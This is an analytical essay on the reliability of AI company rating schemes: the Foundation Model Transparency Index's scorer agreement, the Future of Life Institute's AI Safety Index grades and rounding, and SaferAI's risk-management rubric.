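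Suppose two scorers initially disagreed on 60 of the 480 items, an agreement rate of 87.5%. If the team rewrites the criteria behind 40 of those disagreements and the scorers then agree on all 40, the rate rises to 95.8%. The new wording might work less well for a seventeenth company, whose documents could be ambiguous in ways that the first 16 were not. A cleaner method would be to refine the criteria on four companies, freeze them, and count disagreements on the other 12. That leaves 360 scores, enough to estimate a rate of 90% to within about 3 points if the scores are independent.

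The FMTI's own agreement rate may be slightly inflated for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the low number of disagreements in 2023 to a systematic search, yes-or-no scoring and "the iterative refinement of indicator definitions". They do not say how much of the refinement happened after scoring began.

### From a split score to a published one

One FMTI indicator covers whether a company discloses its policy for keeping and deleting user data. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave the point to OpenAI but not to Anthropic, because Anthropic's public policy left unclear what a deletion request means for data that the company is using, or will use, to train models. A scorer who relied on the indicator's one-line definition could easily have given Anthropic the point. Wan and colleagues do not list the items their scorers disagreed on, so this may not have been one of them, but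 it shows how a disagreement could arise.

If two scorers disagreed about one of Anthropic's disclosures, they would reconcile their scores, and the team would send Anthropic a draft report containing the disclosure, the agreed score and a justification. As Wan and colleagues describe them, these reports do not mark the items on which the scorers had disagreed, so a company cannot tell which of its zeros were disputed.

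The rules for contesting a score have become looser. In 2023 companies had two weeks to respond and could cite only information that had been public by 15 September. Eight of the ten companies contested a total of 70 scores, and their overall scores rose by 1.25 points on average. Bommasani and colleagues found that many of the rebuttals came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant. In 2024 companies exchanged emails and video calls with the researchers over several weeks, and they could add new information.

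The average company revisited 18.9 indicators in 2025, which is about 246 across the 13 companies. The scorers had disagreed on only 138. Even if companies revisited every disputed indicator, at least 108 of their changes were to indicators on which both scorers had agreed. Two matching scores therefore often did not settle an indicator, although many of these changes added information that the scorers had never seen and so do not show that the scorers had made a mistake.

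The response stage mostly raises scores, because a company has good reason to challenge a zero and no reason to report a point it received by mistake. Errors in a company's favour are therefore more likely to remain in the published index than errors against it.

The FMTI process can also create the evidence that it scores. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 FMTI, 8 of 13 companies earned the point on this subject. The two lists of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues, who compare the two results, credit the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index.

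### How far disagreement moves a company's total

Disagreements that are equally likely to go either way partly cancel out in a company's total. Two scorers' totals for a company would then typically differ by about 3.3 points in 2025 and 3.8 in the earlier editions, by the square-root calculation used for the 2023 scores. If every disagreement went the same way, the totals would differ by 10.6 points in 2025 and nearly 15 in the earlier editions. If one scorer were more generous in three out of four disagreements, the difference would be about 5 points in 2025 and 7 in the earlier editions.

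The discussion between the scorers determines how much of this uncertainty remains in the published total. If they always settle on the right answer, none remains. If their discussion is no better than tossing a coin, the published total is as uncertain as a single scorer's. In that worst case, the gap between two companies' published totals has a random error of about 3.3 points, so a gap needs to be more than about 6.4 points (1.96 × 3.3) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

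The 2025 totals are below. Wan and colleagues report most of them directly. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba are calculated from the two companies' combined average and the number of indicators on which they differ. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28 in one passage, but 46 and 31 match the published average.

| Company | Total | Lead over the next company |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 23 |
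| Writer | 72 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 20 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 5 |
| Google | 41 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 8 |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | – |

Only three of the 12 leads are larger than 6.4 points. One is IBM's lead over Writer. The other two separate Wan and colleagues' high, middle and low scorers, so scoring noise is unlikely to have produced those groups. The order within the middle group is much less certain. Anthropic is clearly ahead of OpenAI, and Google is clearly ahead of Meta, but a different pair of scorers could easily have put Amazon above Google or Meta above DeepSeek.

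Comparisons between companies are less reliable if some scorers are more generous than others and different pairs scored different companies. Two equally transparent companies could then end up as much as ten points apart. If the same two people scored every company, the ranking would not be affected, because a strict pair would lower every total. Wan and colleagues say that two team members scored each item but not whether they were the same two throughout.

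Scorers on different teams are more likely to differ in generosity than scorers on the same team. Bommasani and colleagues explain that in the first two editions of the FMTI, scorers usually rounded half-points up and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in grey areas. An outside team that rounded half-points down would disagree with the FMTI mostly by scoring lower, which would reduce totals across the board. The 2024 paper raises the possibility of rounding down in future, partly because it might make grading more consistent.

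Scores on single indicators are less reliable than totals. In the final 2025 scores, Alibaba and DeepSeek have the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators. Two researchers scoring the same company initially agreed on 89.4 indicators on average, so their first scores differed nearly as much as the final scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek. A customer who wants to know whether DeepSeek discloses more than Alibaba on a particular topic should read both companies' disclosures.

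The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, so their totals are comparable, but in the worst case scoring noise could account for a change of up to about 7.5 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and Amazon gained 29, far more than that. Google's gain of 7, Meta's of 6 and OpenAI's of 1 could all be noise.

### Scoring the same company again

OpenAI's result is the closest thing in these editions to a repeat test. The team scored GPT-4 on the same indicators in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI changed only one disclosure, explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Its total rose from 48 to 49. The 2024 paper compares the two editions in 13 large groups of indicators. OpenAI's score was the same in 12 of them and rose by one indicator in the group that includes detection.

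If the final scores were as noisy as the first ones, about 15 of the 100 marks should have changed between editions. Some changes would have cancelled out within a group, but it's very unlikely that this would have happened in all 12. One explanation is that discussion between scorers removes most of the noise, which would make the published totals more reliable than in the worst case above. The other is that the researchers remembered or consulted their 2023 verdicts, and the 2024 paper does not say whether they did. An outside team would be more likely to get the same result if the first explanation is correct.

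Only scorers from outside the team can distinguish between these explanations. Bommasani and colleagues require companies to disclose information explicitly so that "anyone could re-score the developer in the same way". They suggest in a footnote that future editions might use outside scorers to increase reproducibility. Team members still did the scoring in the 2025 edition.

For 2023, Bommasani and colleagues say they published the final score, sources and justification for each item. By then they had merged the two researchers' versions and checked them again after the companies' feedback, so an outsider can see how the team justified a zero but not whether one researcher had wanted to award the point. An outsider would need both researchers' original marks to recalculate the 85.2% or the kappa.

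The company reports from 2024 and 2025 are easier to re-score than the scattered web pages of 2023, because each company's evidence is in one document. The reports also include what companies added or clarified after seeing their draft scores, so an outsider re-scoring them would have fuller and clearer evidence than the first two scorers had. The resulting agreement rate would not be directly comparable with the FMTI's own 85% and 89%.

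## How far do expert reviewers agree when they give letter grades?

Outsiders can't calculate how far the AI Safety Index's expert reviewers agree, whether by percent agreement, an intraclass correlation or any other statistic, because the Future of Life Institute publishes only averages of their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. The FMTI team, by contrast, counted how often its scorers disagreed before they talked. The AI Safety Index averages do give some clues about agreement, and they show how small a change would give several companies a different letter.

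### From evidence to a letter

FLI staff stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June and sent the grading sheets to the seven reviewers the same day. The sheets fill about 85 pages and cover nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: Information Sharing (10 indicators), Current Harms (9), Risk Assessment (6), and Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance & Accountability (4 each).

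For each indicator, reviewers see a definition, the reason for including it, relevant literature and facts about each company, with the company's answers to FLI's survey highlighted. One indicator in Risk Assessment is whether independent experts get meaningful access to test a model before release. The 2026 survey asked companies about their financial and governance ties to these testers. FLI reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, and that OpenAI's external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Another Risk Assessment indicator is whether the company ran controlled experiments on how much its model helps people cause harm. No company had done so for its current flagship model.

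The sheets also list related provisions in the EU's code of practice and in state laws from California, New York and Illinois. FLI tells reviewers that these are background and not a rubric. A separate note explains Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments. One Chinese standard on generative AI security, for instance, carries no penalties of its own, but regulators refer to it when judging whether a company has complied with binding rules. FLI says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises or to follow draft laws and standards, and leaves reviewers to draw their own conclusions. One reviewer could reasonably treat the Chinese standard as nearly law, while another could treat it as optional.

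The reviewer then gives each company a single letter for the whole domain and may add a short justification. The sheets include a scale with absolute standards, so reviewers are not supposed to grade companies relative to one another. The indicators have no fixed weights, though. For example, two reviewers could agree that a company deserves a B on each of the three internal-testing indicators in Risk Assessment and a D on each of the three external-testing ones. If the first reviewer counts internal testing twice as heavily, the company gets 2.33, a C+. If the second counts external testing twice as heavily, it gets 1.67, roughly a C-. Their grades would be two steps apart even though they agree on the facts and on every indicator.

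The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then averages the grades, weighting all six domains equally. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within domains, each Governance indicator would count two and a half times as much toward the overall grade as each Information Sharing indicator. In the Summer 2025 edition, FLI acknowledged that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies". The 2026 edition describes an "inherent tension" between expert discretion and consistency.

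### Traces of disagreement in four editions

FLI has published four editions of the index, each with a different panel.

| Edition | Reviewers | Companies | Indicators | Change in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 6 | 42 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 6 | 7 | 33 | two left, one joined |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | 35 | two joined |
| Summer 2026 | 7 | 9 | 37 | two left, one joined |

The reviewers David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. The scorecards and methodology sections for 2025 and 2026 give no range, standard deviation or agreement coefficient, and neither does the Future of Life Institute's summary page for 2024.

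If reviewers used only the standard letters, a few of their individual grades can be worked out from the numerical scores FLI printed for Risk Assessment in Summer 2025. DeepSeek and xAI both scored 0, so every reviewer who graded them in that domain must have given an F, the lowest grade, which is worth 0. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) scored 0.35. Each letter is worth a whole number of tenths of a point, so three or five reviewers could not have averaged 0.35, but two, four or six could have. For each of those numbers, the only combination that works is an even split between F and D-, which is worth 0.7.

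MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored 2.54 in Risk Assessment. By the same arithmetic, only five or seven reviewers could have produced that average. The score may be unreliable, because the article also lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, while FLI's own ranking has them the other way round.

FLI says reviewers disagreed about the weaker companies on Governance & Accountability. Some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any whistleblowing or retaliation incidents there. Both remarks are true. The reviewers differed on whether a lack of evidence should count against a company, which the sheets leave them to decide. In Risk Assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests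 for autonomous research and scheming. They may have disagreed about which company is better, or just chosen to mention different things.

FLI staff choose which comments to quote, and their summaries and press coverage seem to credit some opinions to more reviewers than the detailed findings do. In the detailed findings on Safety Frameworks, "one reviewer" judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI's executive summary attributes this argument to "reviewers" and applies it to four companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) attributes it to "the panel". Similarly, one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for mitigating existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The summary drops "sensible" and has "panelists" calling the efforts of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind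 and Meta "entirely inadequate". Other reviewers may well have agreed, but readers can't check whether they did. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition that carried the complaint about its retreat, so either the complaint had little effect on the average or the reviewers saw improvements elsewhere in the framework.

### Should FLI keep the grades confidential?

In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute said that individual grades stay confidential "to ensure candid assessment". This concern is reasonable because the reviewers are volunteers, mostly academics, and AI companies fund research, hire graduates and decide which outsiders get special access to their models. A professor who gave a company an F might worry about her students' job prospects, and a company might find it easier to attack one harsh grader than to answer the criticism.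 Publishing grades by name could also create false agreement, because reviewers might move towards the grade they expect their colleagues to give.

However, the reviewers' names are already public, and several criticise companies openly. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2026 results. Confidentiality probably matters less to him than to a reviewer who has not taken a public position.

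When individual grades are confidential, very different panels can look identical. Suppose seven reviewers grade OpenAI's risk assessment as B, B-, B-, B-, B-, C and C. The average is 2.54, the same as if they had given A, A-, B, B-, B-, D and D-. The first panel broadly agrees that OpenAI's work is mediocre to good. In the second, two experts think it is excellent, two think it is close to failing, and the published C+ describes almost nobody's opinion. Policymakers should treat these two results differently, but they see a C+ in both cases.

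Releasing anonymised grades would meet most of both concerns, if FLI did it carefully. Replacing names with codes isn't enough, because reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise. If Reviewer 4 graded only the governance domains, a company could probably guess who that was. It would be safer to publish an unordered list of grades for each company and domain, such as "B, B-, B-, C+, C", with nothing linking the lists. Outsiders could still calculate Krippendorff's alpha from these lists, because it doesn't depend on which reviewer gave which grade.

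Unlinked lists would still expose some reviewers' grades. Unanimous grades reveal what everyone gave, as the zeros from Summer 2025 already do, and readers might guess that a lone F among several Cs came from an outspoken critic. FLI could merge or withhold lists from domains with very few graders. Unlinked lists would also hide whether the same reviewer is harsh in every domain, but FLI could calculate that privately and publish the answer. It could already publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain without releasing any individual grades. Protecting reviewers' candour is a good reason to hide who gave which grade, but it does not justify hiding how much the reviewers disagreed.

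### What averaging seven opinions achieves

Even if individual reviewers disagree a lot, their average can be fairly dependable, because personal quirks partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, estimates how much this helps:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer (the intraclass correlation for a single rater), k is the number of reviewers, and R is the reliability of their average. The formula is the one for the intraclass correlation of an average, rearranged to use only r and k. For example, if r is 0.3 and there are seven reviewers, R is 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75.

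| Reviewers in the average | If one reviewer's reliability is 0.3 | If it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The true value of r for FLI's overall grades is unknown but probably above 0.5. The nine overall scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85. With that spread, r would be as low as 0.5 only if reviewers' overall opinions of the same company had a standard deviation of about 0.8, most of a full letter. That seems like a lot for experts reading the same evidence. However, much of the reliability would come from easy distinctions. Any seven experts would put Anthropic (2.66) above Mistral (0.33), but their agreement on that is little evidence that they can separate two companies in the middle.

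Missing grades make the average less reliable because some domain scores come from fewer than seven reviewers. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain, but its description of the 2026 procedure does not include this rule. Going from seven reviewers to three lowers a reliability of 0.88 to 0.75, and one of 0.75 to 0.56. Every domain counts equally in the overall grade, so one reviewer's grade in a domain with three reviewers counts more than twice as much as one in a domain with seven.

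Grades may also depend on which reviewers are missing. The formula assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, but FLI assigns them to domains by expertise, and specialists may be stricter about their own subject. If the people most worried about losing control of AI grade Existential Safety while others skip it, all the companies will score lower there. This would not change the ranking within the domain, but it would lower the overall letters and make the domain look weaker than the others. Strict grading probably can't explain the whole gap, since no company has scored above a D+ in Existential Safety in the last three editions, each graded by a different panel.

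Averaging also can't remove errors that all the reviewers share, such as those caused by a document missing from the sheets. R is an estimate of how well the panel's average would match the average of seven other similar experts reading the same sheets. A panel of company safety officers or insurance underwriters might give quite different grades.

### How close companies are to another letter

FLI turns a score into a letter grade by rounding down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. Four of the nine companies are within 0.04 points of a grade boundary.

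| Company | Score | Letter | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 below a B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 below a C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.01 above a C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.02 above a D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.12 below a D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.13 below a D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 below a D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 below a D- |
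| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 below a D- |

One reviewer raising a company by a full letter in one domain would add at least 0.024 to its overall score (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, if all seven reviewers graded the domain). The increase would be 0.033 with five graders and 0.056 with three. Even 0.024 would almost certainly turn OpenAI's overall C into a C+, because FLI rounds scores to two decimals and OpenAI's shortfall is therefore between 0.015 and 0.025. One reviewer lowering a grade by a full letter in one domain would drop Google DeepMind to a C- overall, and almost certainly Meta to a D. If only three reviewers graded a domain, one of them raising OpenAI from a C+ to a B- there, a step worth 0.4, would add 0.022 and probably also give it a C+ overall.

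FLI rounds scores down, which affects the grades even more than any one reviewer does. Rounding to the nearest letter would also be defensible, and it would change six of the nine grades without any change in the reviewers' opinions. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D. DeepSeek and xAI would get a D- instead of failing, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F.

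Letter grades also distort the distances between companies. Axios correctly reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, but OpenAI scored 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind and only 0.02 below the cutoff for Anthropic's letter grade.

The scores are not precise enough to support the full ranking. Suppose that reviewers' overall opinions of a company have a standard deviation of 0.4, a fairly optimistic guess that is slightly more than one step on the letter scale. The average of seven reviewers would then have a standard error of 0.15, and the gap between two companies' averages a standard error of about 0.21. Two companies would need to be about 0.42 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. By that standard, Google DeepMind is clearly ahead of Meta, and Meta's lead over Z.ai is just about large enough. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is also large enough,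 but its lead of 0.38 over OpenAI falls slightly short. None of the gaps between neighbouring companies from Z.ai down to Mistral is large enough.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the extreme case, with scores of 0.88 and 0.87. They received the same letter in five domains. In the sixth, Governance & Accountability, Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai an F, so averaging the published letters would put Alibaba Cloud ahead. FLI ranks Z.ai higher only because of differences within letter grades, which its scorecard doesn't show.

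Governance is also the domain in which reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies with nothing to evaluate, including Z.ai. The step from an F to a D- is the largest on the scale, at 0.7 points. If one reviewer raised Z.ai's grade from an F to a D-, its overall score would rise by at least 0.017, more than its lead over Alibaba Cloud. A reviewer who gave Z.ai a D- for its clean record could therefore have reversed fifth and sixth place by giving it an F for lack of evidence. It is reasonable to treat the two companies as tied.

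### Did OpenAI's grade really fall?

OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, and FLI gives two different letters for the new score. Its scorecard shows a C with a downward arrow, but the text beside it lists OpenAI as "C+, 2.28". Rounding to the nearest letter can't explain the discrepancy, since the same sentence lists Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+ when the nearest letter is a B-.

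The panel also changed between the two editions, which alone could have produced the drop. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, Robert Trager joined, and six reviewers served on both. Suppose that everyone graded every domain, that the six continuing reviewers gave OpenAI the same grades both times, and that Trager's grades matched their average. If the two who left had given OpenAI grades averaging 0.12 points higher than the others did, their departure would have lowered its score by 0.03. A 0.12-point gap requires only about five of their twelve grades to be one step higher. FLI could test this without revealing any individual's grades by comparing the six continuing reviewers' averages across the two editions.

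FLI also added two indicators to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and on military use. They probably didn't cause OpenAI's drop, since its grade in that domain rose from C- to C. OpenAI's grades also rose in Existential Safety, fell in Risk Assessment, Governance, and Information Sharing, and stayed the same in Safety Frameworks. Its overall score changed little because these larger changes partly offset each other. Anthropic's letter grade changed in all six domains, but its overall score moved by only 0.01.

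The eight companies graded in both editions lost an average of 0.16 points, over five times OpenAI's loss. Six of the eight received lower grades in Risk Assessment. Companies may have become less careful, or the reviewers may have become stricter, perhaps because they expect more as models become more capable. If the reviewers were stricter, OpenAI's practices might have improved while its grade fell. A journalist or regulator should read the change from C+ to C as no measurable change.

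Larger movements are harder to attribute to changes in the panel. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65. For the change of reviewers alone to explain this, on the same assumptions, the two who left would have had to give xAI about a B- on average while the other six gave it an F, which is hard to believe. Part of the fall also has a documented reason. Answering FLI's survey is itself an indicator, and xAI answered both surveys in 2025 but not the one in 2026. Meta ignored both 2025 surveys but answered in 2026, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. That rise is more doubtful than xAI's fall, because a gap of about 0.9 points between the departing reviewers and the rest would be enough to produce it, and nobody outside FLI knows whether gaps of that size are common.

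## Which judgments divide graders, and why?

Graders are likely to disagree more often about whether a disclosure is good enough than about whether it exists. Suppose companies' statements on a topic are spread evenly from 0, for silence, to 100, for everything a reader could want to know. On a presence indicator, Ann awards the point for anything above 2, while Bo ignores passing mentions and requires at least 5, so they disagree on 3% of the scores. On an adequacy indicator, Ann requires 40 and Bo requires 60, so they disagree on 20%.

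A scale with more steps makes exact agreement harder because each added step adds a threshold. SaferAI's seven-step scale has six. If Ann and Bo disagreed by 5 points on where each threshold falls, they would give different scores to 30% of the statements, though never by more than one step. The FMTI team chose yes-or-no scoring in 2023 partly to avoid this. Bommasani and colleagues argue that one sharp distinction makes scoring less subjective, but accept that it can leave out information a finer scale would capture.

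Real statements aren't spread evenly along the line, and this can reverse the pattern. Graders tend to agree on an adequacy indicator if every company does badly. For example, all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on SaferAI's criterion for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Presence indicators can divide graders when the evidence is hard to find. Overlooking one footnote can change a yes to a no, but it might lower a score on a graded scale by only one step.

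### Where the disagreements come from

Two graders can give different scores because one of them missed something. Human graders are probably most likely to miss evidence about matters such as usage policies, judging by the FMTI team's comparison of human searchers with an AI agent. For each company, the agent found more than the people on 3 to 14 of the "downstream" indicators, which cover a model's use and the policies that govern it. It found more on at most one of the "upstream" indicators, which cover data and computing power. Wan and colleagues think that upstream facts usually require someone to read a few documents in depth, and that the agent is better at picking up information scattered across many pages.

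Graders can also read the same passage and interpret the rubric differently. One SaferAI criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The checklist requires the company to set this out "clearly and explicitly" but allows a qualitative definition, such as a scenario. Meta's framework describes an AI system that breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. One grader could treat this scenario as the limit of what Meta will accept. Another could object that it describes a harm but not how much risk of that harm Meta would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues seem to have taken the stricter view, since they scored every company below 25% on risk tolerance.

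Graders sometimes disagree because the company's document is vague, even when the rubric is clear. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. Google DeepMind's framework includes the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI deducts marks for such language but doesn't set the size of the deduction, so two graders who agree that a sentence is vague could still score it differently, one placing it one step below a firm promise and the other two. On some criteria, SaferAI also gives credit for outside auditing even without a firm public commitment, so the same phrase can affect the score more on one criterion than on another.

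Finally, graders can agree on what the rubric and the document mean and still want different amounts of evidence. Cohere excludes radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks from its framework because, it says, studies of these risks use immature methods and often lack clear threat models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions, so Cohere got at most 10%, which on SaferAI's scale means it "barely acknowledged" the matter. A grader who wanted only a stated reason would probably have scored Cohere higher, but one who wanted a convincing reason for each excluded risk might not have.

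These causes produce different patterns of disagreement when two people score everything separately. An ambiguous criterion produces disagreements about many companies on that one criterion, while an ambiguous framework produces disagreements about one company on many criteria. If one grader has higher standards, most of the differences go in the same direction. Disagreements caused by missed evidence disappear once the graders exchange quotations. Readers can't see these patterns if a project publishes only its final scores.

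### How SaferAI arrived at 780 scores

One SaferAI researcher initially scored risk governance, and a second scored the remaining three parts of the rubric. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, checking that the team had treated companies consistently and that its reasoning was sound.

Reviewing an existing score can make agreement look higher than dual coding would, because a reviewer who sees "25%" next to a quotation and reasoning tends to ask whether 25% is wrong, rather than what score she would have given. People also tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a reviewer working alone would have scored 200 of the 780 items differently, but after reading the reasoning she finds 150 of those existing scores defensible and challenges only 50. Independent agreement would have been 74%, but counting only her challenges as disagreements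 would give 94%.

Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Any team that follows this procedure will finish with few disagreements, whether its members began by agreeing on 60% of the scores or on 95%. Each item had only one initial score, so there was no way to measure agreement before the discussion. The reviewers may have caught many mistakes, but outsiders can't tell how many.

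Dividing the rubric between two researchers also makes it hard to compare its four parts. SaferAI calculates a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. The ceiling is 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still immature. That is plausible, but a governance scorer who gave high marks more readily would produce the same pattern. There is no sign in the median scores that the governance scorer was generous overall, since the median was 20% for governance and 21% for risk treatment.

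Peer ceilings are probably a little too high in any case, because the highest of twelve scores is more likely than the others to be too generous. If a scorer is sometimes a step too generous and sometimes a step too strict, the errors roughly cancel in an average but not in a peer ceiling.

SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of rationale and suggested improvements, or about 130 words per score, instead of an agreement rate. The rationale helps readers work out why a score might be wrong, which an agreement rate can't do. For example, Stelling and colleagues write in their summary that OpenAI and Meta both give criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the risks they leave out fail those criteria. Yet OpenAI scored above 10% for explaining its exclusions and Meta did not. Readers can use the published quotations to check whether OpenAI's framework contains something more or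 whether the scoring was inconsistent.

The quotations are less useful for finding what the scorer overlooked. SaferAI gives 0% only when the framework doesn't mention a criterion at all, so one relevant sentence would overturn the score, but a reader who doubts a 0% has to search the framework for that sentence. A reader who wants to test the scoring also has to ignore the published reasoning at first, or she will be in the same position as SaferAI's reviewers.

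Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. SaferAI's researchers may therefore know what an ambiguous sentence was meant to convey, which could make them more generous than an outsider who has only the text.

### Defending 25% and 50%

SaferAI's scale combines how much detail a framework gives with how far the company seems to have put a practice in place.

| Score | Detail | Implementation |
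|---|---|---|
| 0% | no mention | no evidence |
| 10% | "minimal reference" | awareness of the idea, almost no plan |
| 25% | "limited information" | the company has started thinking about it |
| 50% | "decent information" | partial, with a structured approach and important gaps |
| 75% | "substantial detail" | thorough, with minor gaps |
| 90% | "comprehensive detail" | complete, robust and mature |
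| 100% | "exceptional depth" | exemplary |

The two columns usually rise together, but a framework can be further along in one than the other. One governance criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic got 75% because its framework documents a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% because their frameworks mention a related role without giving details.

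A grader who looks mainly at the detail column would defend 25%, because a bare mention is limited information and the role isn't quite the one the criterion requires. A grader who looks mainly at implementation could defend 50%. If someone already holds a related job, the company has done more than start thinking about the matter, and a role without a clear description fits "partial, with important gaps" well. Even 10% is arguable, because an adjacent role shows only that the company knows such officers exist. The best choice is probably 25%, because a bare mention is weak evidence of a structured approach, but a careful grader could reach any of the three.

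This choice hardly matters for a single criterion. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by 0.4 percentage points. But a grader who gives credit for adjacent roles will probably give credit for half-finished practices elsewhere too. If that changed 13 of the 65 scores from 25% to 50%, the total would rise by 5 points, compared with a median company total of 18%.

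### Disclosures that did not earn the point

The FMTI's yes-or-no scores don't show the many cases in which a company disclosed something but the team judged it insufficient. One indicator in the 2024 edition covered the people who created a model's training data, and only one of the 14 developers earned the point. AI21 Labs wrote that most people with internet access are wealthy, younger, male and from industrialised countries. A lenient grader might accept this because web pages are a common source of training data, but the statement describes internet users in general and doesn't identify who wrote the text that AI21 Labs used.

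Several companies that year said they paid data workers more than the local minimum wage. Bommasani and colleagues awarded no points for this, though they thought the information was valuable to publish. A grader who wanted to know whether workers were badly paid might have accepted the statement, but one who wanted the actual wages would not have.

The same problem arose in 2025. The first indicator in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the FMTI, covers the methods a company uses to acquire data. OpenAI's documentation for its o3 model lists public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI scored 0. A grader could defend a 1 because the passage identifies several sources. The case for a 0 is that the passage introduces the list with "including", so a reader can't tell whether it is complete.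 OpenAI also doesn't say there whether it trained the model on synthetic data (data generated by other AI models), which the FMTI counts as a separate method.

Some critics thought the FMTI was too lenient. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) objected that GPT-4 had earned half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" even though OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made the model. Writing on the blog of the open-model research group EleutherAI, they argued that an index designed for researchers would give GPT-4 a 0 instead of a 48. The dispute is partly about which indicators belong in the index, since they also complained that some items apply only to companies that sell access to models. But it also shows that two informed groups can read the same documents and disagree widely about what counts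 as disclosure.

Wan and colleagues later accepted part of this criticism. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". They no longer consider that statement a useful disclosure.

Bommasani and colleagues sometimes seem to depart from their own written rules when scoring. They say that they award points to companies that explicitly state they do not share information about an indicator. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4 stated that it contained no details about hardware or training compute. Under a literal reading of the rule, OpenAI would have received at least two of the seven points for compute in 2023, one for hardware and one for training compute, but it received only one. The standards for individual indicators may have overridden the general rule. An outside team with only the general rule would have given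 a higher score.

Companies' rebuttals exposed other ambiguities. In 2023 the team kept most of the scores that companies contested, but clarified definitions and justifications that the companies had misunderstood. The team had also sometimes found information that it thought satisfied an indicator when the company did not. In 2024, when companies wrote their own reports, the team stopped looking for such information and gave a zero unless the company explicitly claimed the disclosure.

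A stricter rule of this kind makes scoring easier to repeat. The 2024 paper gives the example of who owns the hardware used to train a model. If a company doesn't say that it owns the hardware because it considers this obvious, it gets a zero, and the grader doesn't have to decide how obvious the answer is. But some zeros then reflect a company's reporting style rather than secrecy.

Rebuttals also showed problems with how some indicators were designed. Several companies asked for "not applicable" on items that didn't suit their business, but the yes-or-no scoring did not allow it. The 2024 paper cited the companies' misreadings as a reason to consider splitting broad indicators into narrower ones. The 2025 edition split some of them, for example by replacing the indicator on data sources with separate ones on the languages and subjects that the training data covers.

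### What graders of clinical trials disagree about

Projects that grade AI documents rarely publish agreement rates for different types of item. STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, has looser and stricter wordings of some requirements, so it would suit testing whether wording affects agreement. Two graders could apply both wordings to the same model reports and compare how often they disagreed. No such comparison seems to have been published.

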